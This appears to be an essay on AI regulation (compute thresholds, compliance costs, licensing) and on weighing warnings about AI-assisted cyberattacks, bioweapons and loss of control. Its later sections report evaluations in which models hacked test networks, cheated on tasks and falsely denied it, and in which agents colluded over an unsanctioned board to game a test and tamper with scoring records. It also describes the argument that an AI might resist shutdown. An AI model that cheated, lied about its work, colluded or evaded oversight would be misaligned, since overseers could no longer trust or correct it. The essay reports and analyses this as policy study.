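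This reply has the same weakness as the interest argument, and Andreessen's investments have no bearing on Metcalf's argument. A better answer is that Metcalf's reasoning also applies to inaction. An industry with enough influence to sway a safety agency may also have enough to stop lawmakers from creating one, which would usually suit it better. His argument therefore supports choosing rules that are hard to bend and being suspicious when an industry persuades lawmakers to have none.

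*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but doubts that AI companies are the main threat to one. It says that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, a concession that does not help its case against central regulation. It expects a central regulator to face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. Lawyers might, for instance, ask for a rule that only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, and present it as a way to protect the public from AI mistakes. This would be the entry-barrier capture that Stigler described, with AI companies as the newcomers.

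### Who has to comply?

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Every developer that has trained a model above this threshold must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only developers whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million the previous year must also publish and follow a safety plan.

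The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Governor Hochul's changes replaced this threshold with California's, which is $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. The removal would be evidence of capture that weakens rules if someone could trace it to a company and show that the audits would have been worth their cost.

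The EU's AI Act has much lower thresholds for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act has no exemption based on revenue, though it says small companies should have simpler ways to comply.

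A rough calculation shows how much money a company would need to reach each threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. These assumptions are roughly right. The same calculation gives $4.6 million for V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2024 using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million.

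| Duties | Operations used in training | Revenue | Rough cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, basic | Over 10²³ | Any | $140,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | Any | $14 million |
| California, basic | Over 10²⁶ | Any | $140 million |
| California, full | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | $140 million |
| New York, full | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | $140 million |

Developing a model costs more than the final training alone, because a company also has to pay its researchers and run many experiments first. An ordinary start-up will not cross the American thresholds, and most start-ups use somebody else's model anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts an existing model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training.

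The thresholds will catch poorer companies as computation gets cheaper. If the price halves, a company can cross the Californian threshold for $70 million. The Commission can change its systemic-risk threshold, and a Californian agency has to recommend updates to that state's definitions every year. Raising a threshold could be a sensible correction or a favour to companies that want to escape the rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that the industry had tried to get the EU's compute threshold raised while officials were negotiating the Act.

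### What does compliance cost?

The American frontier laws are too new to have produced much evidence on cost, but the revenue threshold limits how heavy the burden can be. California's full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, compliance would take 1 per cent of revenue only if it cost about $5 million a year, which is enough to employ about a dozen well-paid specialists.

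The penalties are also light for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that small is unlikely to stop a company with strong reasons to break the rules. This problem is closer to what critics of weak regulation fear.

Better cost estimates exist for another part of the EU's AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties have yet to take effect. In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated the cost of the quality management system that the Act would require. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

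The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, used these figures to argue that a small company with a high-risk product could face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. Members of the Brussels team objected that this exaggerated the burden, because many companies already had a quality management system and most AI products would not count as high-risk. Both sides had funders with a stake in the law. The European Commission, which had proposed it, paid for the Brussels study, and technology companies help to fund ITIF.

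Even the lower estimate would be hard on a very small company. A company with sales of €2 million a year and no existing system would spend 10 to 17 per cent of one year's sales on setting one up, and then nearly 4 per cent every year. For a company with sales of €500 million, the annual cost would be about 0.01 per cent of sales. These duties could favour established firms.

But warnings of extinction did not produce the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed them in April 2021, mainly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, two years before the heads of the leading AI companies signed their statement on extinction. Fear of catastrophe did help bring about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which came after the warnings, but these laws reserve their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. In these cases, at least, the rules most likely to hurt small companies did not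 come from that fear.

### Open models

Developers of open-weight models have better reason to worry. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A developer above the European threshold has to keep reducing the model's risks, which is difficult when it has no control over the copies other people have downloaded.

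SB 53 doesn't exempt open models, but it lets each developer write its own safety plan. A developer can write one it will be able to follow after release, for example by doing more of its testing beforehand. This makes the law less of a barrier for open models, and also less demanding for other developers.

Exemptions for open models can serve companies' interests too. Yew and Judge report that in 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final Act did include an exemption. They also say people dispute whether Llama counts as open source, since "open" has no settled meaning and a company can gain by defining it loosely. The Commission's guidelines make this harder by denying the exemption to models whose licences restrict who may use them or for what purpose.

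One of the clearest examples of lobbying in the interviews involved a newcomer, Mistral. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who helped to found the company and then lobbied for a change to the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the act's requirements. Mistral had good reason to fear that the rules would help its larger American competitors, but it was also asking for weaker rules for itself. A small company's complaint about barriers to entry therefore needs checking as much as a large company's request for regulation.

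### Growing companies

Few companies are likely to stay small just to avoid the full duties of the American laws. By the estimate above, a company with annual revenue just below $500 million would spend about 28 per cent of it on one training run for a frontier model. Such a company would almost certainly depend on investors who expected it to become much larger, and a few million dollars in compliance costs would not change their plans.

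The revenue threshold has a different flaw. A start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains an extremely capable model, but has nothing to sell yet, faces only California's basic duties. New York's original threshold, based on spending, would have covered it. The change to revenue made the RAISE Act less effective at covering dangerous models and more lenient toward well-funded newcomers, whereas established firms trying to keep rivals out would want stricter rules for newcomers.

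Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more likely to hold back a growing company, because it applies regardless of revenue. A start-up with $14 million to spend on training could face the same duties as Google. The number of new apps fell after the GDPR, which is a reason to watch for a similar effect here. But the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect on the number of new developers.

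### Licences

The fear of entry barriers is most justified for licensing. The system Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would have required companies to get government permission before releasing a model. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no such requirement.

Waiting for approval is much more expensive for a newcomer. If a start-up spends $20 million a month and an agency takes nine months to approve its first model, the start-up spends $180 million before it can sell anything. An established firm that applies on the same day can keep selling its previous model while it waits. If lawmakers also exempted models already on sale, the established firm would have the same advantage that the scrubber rule gave older power stations.

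A compute threshold does not solve this problem. It exempts small companies that were never going to compete at the frontier, but a serious challenger has to exceed it. The agency would also have to decide which tests a model must pass, and the companies already at the frontier would have the most experience with such tests. Even if they recommended the methods they knew best in good faith, those methods could put a company that worked differently at a disadvantage.

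Governments license aircraft and nuclear reactors despite similar problems, because an unsafe one can kill many people. If an AI model could do comparable harm, a licence would be meant to keep out developers that couldn't show their models were safe. Lawmakers could still reduce the advantage to established firms by setting a deadline for decisions, charging fees in proportion to revenue and requiring models already on sale to pass the same tests. They could also make the agency publish each refusal and its reasons, so outsiders could see whether it was rejecting unsafe models or merely unfamiliar companies.

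## How do warnings about AI fare on the tests for a sound warning?

People who think an AI model could do at least as much harm as an unsafe aircraft or reactor usually warn that criminals and hostile states will use AI to attack computer systems, that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon, or that developers will lose control of AI, which might then kill everyone. These three warnings have little in common except the technology, so each should be judged separately on the six tests for a sound warning.

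### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software, use it to get into one machine, and move from there to whatever is worth stealing or breaking. Skilled people do this slowly and expensively, which limits the number of attacks. An AI model that did the work for a few hundred dollars would remove much of that limit. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

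Researchers can test each of those steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network was weakly defended, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

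AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test could produce a reassuring result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

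AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first, which AISI had meant them to do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but not of their chance of success against a well-run company, because the missing defenders and the faulty router made Zero Energy easier.

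Peter Haigh of the NCSC made the same distinction. He said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or slip past a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many of those are less secure than Zero Energy was.

Evidence from real attacks is less clear. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Officials linked AI to attacks that autumn on the European Commission, the Canadian foreign ministry and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. In the Commission's case, investigators reportedly detected a freely available hacking tool driven by a language model,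 according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

The British case has less evidence behind it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled but did not say how, and Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested AI (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Speed is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have used ordinary automated tools for decades.

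AISI and the NCSC understand both the technology and the harm, and neither sells AI models. They aren't completely disinterested, since their budgets may grow with the threat, but inventing a result would be risky because OpenAI could dispute it.

### Biological weapons

To cause an epidemic, someone would have to choose a germ, get the materials, produce it in a laboratory and release it. A chatbot could plainly help with reading and planning, but it is much less clear that it could replace the practical skill biologists learn in the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Better advice might have prevented that mistake, though the cult had other problems.

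Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical part directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory during the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a stand-in chosen for research. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

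The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on the individual tasks.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

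AI seemed to help modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored, and 69 per cent of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

The models often gave people wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Participants with AI also thought less of its help at the end than in the second week.

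These results count against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a competent virologist. They don't show what a 2026 model could do, particularly if it made fewer mistakes with sequences, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who would start with the bench skills the novices lacked.

Developers have relied on a different kind of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That was a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that the models were dangerous, because a poor test would also fail to rule out danger from a harmless model.

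### Loss of control

For the fear of extinction to come true, a chain of events would have to happen. Developers would have to build systems that outperform people at most skilled work. Those systems would have to pursue aims nobody intended and get around the people supervising them. People would then have to fail to regain control, and the outcome would have to kill everyone.

AISI has found evidence of unintended aims and evasion on a small scale. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and that most denied it when asked. A supervisor who relied on these denials would have been misled, whether or not the models intended to deceive. A false denial does not prove that intention, because models often describe their own behaviour wrongly.

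Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a long task on its own. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, counted 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. All 19 failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. Most came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, and AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

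The setting explains some of this. The legal news service Out-Law points out that AISI had disabled safeguards, asked the agents to hack, given them internet access and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. Out-Law also mentions that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is hard to believe, because AISI has no product and had to admit that its own security was inadequate. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after two months.

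The larger incident, also in July, was the break-in at Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI controlled their access, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

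According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on their test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with its records.

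This is fairly direct evidence that agents can pursue a score instead of the task their developers intended, and can cooperate to do so. It is not evidence that they wanted power or meant to harm anyone. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The claim that it was a major warning shot is easier to support than the claim that it might be the last, because people noticed the agents and stopped them.

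No incident has come close to the last two steps, so the case for them rests on reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a capable enough system might seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its aim. If it were much better than people at planning, they might not be able to stop it, and they might die because it took resources they depend on.

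The argument is coherent, but each "might" stands for a probability that nobody has measured. The table gives two sets of invented figures for the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Evidence so far | Doubter | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most skilled work | Rapid progress, but uneven across fields | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| It pursues unintended aims | Cheating in tests, and the Hugging Face incident | 0.5 | 0.8 |
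| It gets around its supervisors | Brief episodes that people later discovered | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| People can't regain control | None, only reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nobody survives | None, only reasoning | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All five | | 0.4% | 10% |

The worrier's total is about 25 times the doubter's. The first three steps account for a factor of 2.5 and the last two for a factor of 10, so most of the disagreement is about the last two steps, which have no evidence. If next year's incidents persuaded the doubter to accept the worrier's figures for the first three steps, the doubter's total would rise to only about 1 per cent.

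### What do the experts disagree about?

Real estimates differ about as much as those invented figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to debate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group's view changed much over months of debate.

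In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

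Knowing how to build a model does not make someone an expert on this risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and reported in 2025 that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point about resources and shutdown. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because only people who are already worried learn them.

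Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. He argues that people have almost no experience of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio wants developers to build systems that predict and explain but have no goals of their own, which would break the chain at its second step. The report he chaired is more restrained. It came out in February 2026, five months before the agents reached Hugging Face, and said that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control and that experts disagreed about how likely it was.

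Critics dispute different steps in Hinton's argument. Yann LeCun rejects the first step for present technology because he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build other systems whose goals include firm limits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts about language models. But Marcus has called for strict regulation for years and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous too.

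In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concentrate on the fourth step. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. They argue that people decide how much access to give a system, and can use audits, monitoring and restricted permissions without solving the problem of its aims. The Hugging Face incident complicates this view because the agents gained access that nobody had granted. But it also supports their advice, since better restrictions and monitoring were what was missing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough as agents improve.

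Experts argue much less about whether AI helps hackers than about how much it helps, and whether defenders will gain more by using the same models to find and repair flaws. On biology, they disagree about whether a chatbot adds much to what a novice can find online. Hong and colleagues have shown how to test this.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its creators. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

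Sceptics have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, and for that model they have a good case. Outside researchers showed that it could be adapted to write extremist propaganda, but hardly anyone seems to have used it that way. People did use later models for spam and fake news sites, so OpenAI was right about the type of misuse but several years early. The nine-month delay did little harm, although it made the next warning from OpenAI's former staff sound like a repeat.

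Hinton has also made a bad prediction. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists nearly a decade later.

People have also underestimated AI. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June, but a Google model scored 50 per cent. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. LeCun said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but models were answering such questions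 correctly within about a year.

AISI made the same kind of mistake with hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and two models then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

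Forecasters who have so often underestimated AI's abilities may also be too confident that it will stay manageable. But their errors mostly concern the first step of the chain. If a superforecaster raised the probability of that step from 0.4 to 0.9, an extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent would rise to about 0.86 per cent.

Forecasts of harm from AI have a more mixed record than forecasts of its abilities. In January 2024 the NCSC said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years, mostly by improving familiar techniques. The pattern it now reports fits that forecast well, but the marked rise began some months after the two years ended. The NCSC is also judging its own forecast. Its latest warning, in *Cyber chief* (2026), is that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Outsiders should be able to tell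 whether it was right by the end of 2028.

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might give many people the missing knowledge they would need to carry out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, and his forecast has been neither publicly confirmed nor refuted. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack with AI's help, but he predicted that AI might make people able to attack, not that they would. The only large laboratory trial used models from the middle of the period, so it doesn't show what later models can do.

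One early warning about losing control of machines was a successful prediction. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue the purpose people had put into it instead of the one they really wanted, and act too fast for them to intervene. AI agents that attack another company to improve a test score closely fit his description, but they don't confirm warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

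### Are the remedies in proportion?

To defend against AI-assisted attacks, the NCSC advises repairing flaws within hours, taking old systems offline, using passkeys and keeping tested backups. Haigh said none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These measures also stop human attackers, so they would be worth paying for even if AI made no further progress.

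The same is true of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder for anyone to obtain dangerous material, whether or not they use a chatbot. Filters on the models have a clearer drawback, since they sometimes block legitimate questions from researchers, but a company can loosen them quickly if newer trials are reassuring.

Remedies for loss of control range from incident reports to a worldwide ban on more powerful AI. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would mean about 31 million expected deaths among 8.2 billion people, which would justify outside testing and better containment if those measures reduced the risk at all. But a lasting ban would give up medical and economic benefits, and rival governments would have to enforce it against one another. A ban is proportionate only for somebody who accepts figures close to the worrier's and thinks it would work.

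Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one failure would do more damage. They prefer measures that help in many possible futures, such as stronger cyber defences and reporting requirements. Many people who fear extinction would support those too, but would not think they were enough.

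### Marks for the three warnings

| Test | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control, up to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | **Met.** Researchers can test each step separately | **Partly met.** The steps are clear, but it is uncertain how far advice can replace laboratory skill | **Partly met.** The early steps are specific and the last two are vague |
| Evidence that could have come out otherwise | **Met.** An older model failed the test that two newer ones passed | **Partly met.** A trial could have shown a large effect but found no significant one, using mid-2025 models | **Partly met.** Tests and incidents support the early steps, and nothing tests the last two |
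| Knowledge of the technology and the harm | **Met.** AISI and the NCSC know both | **Met.** Hong and colleagues tested the models in a working laboratory | **Partly met.** Hinton and Bengio know the technology, but nobody has experience of the harm |
| What experts disagree about | **Met.** Mostly the size and speed of the danger | **Partly met.** Whether AI adds much to the internet for a novice | **Not met.** Whether the danger exists at all |
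| Earlier predictions | **Partly met.** The misuse of GPT-2 did not appear at the time, but later forecasts were roughly right or too low | **Not met.** The 2023 forecast remains unconfirmed | **Partly met.** Wiener foresaw the unintended aims, but no forecast of the later steps has come true |
| Remedy in proportion | **Met.** The defences also work against human attackers | **Met.** Screening is useful anyway, and filters are easy to loosen | **Partly met.** Testing and containment pass easily, but a lasting ban depends on disputed probabilities |
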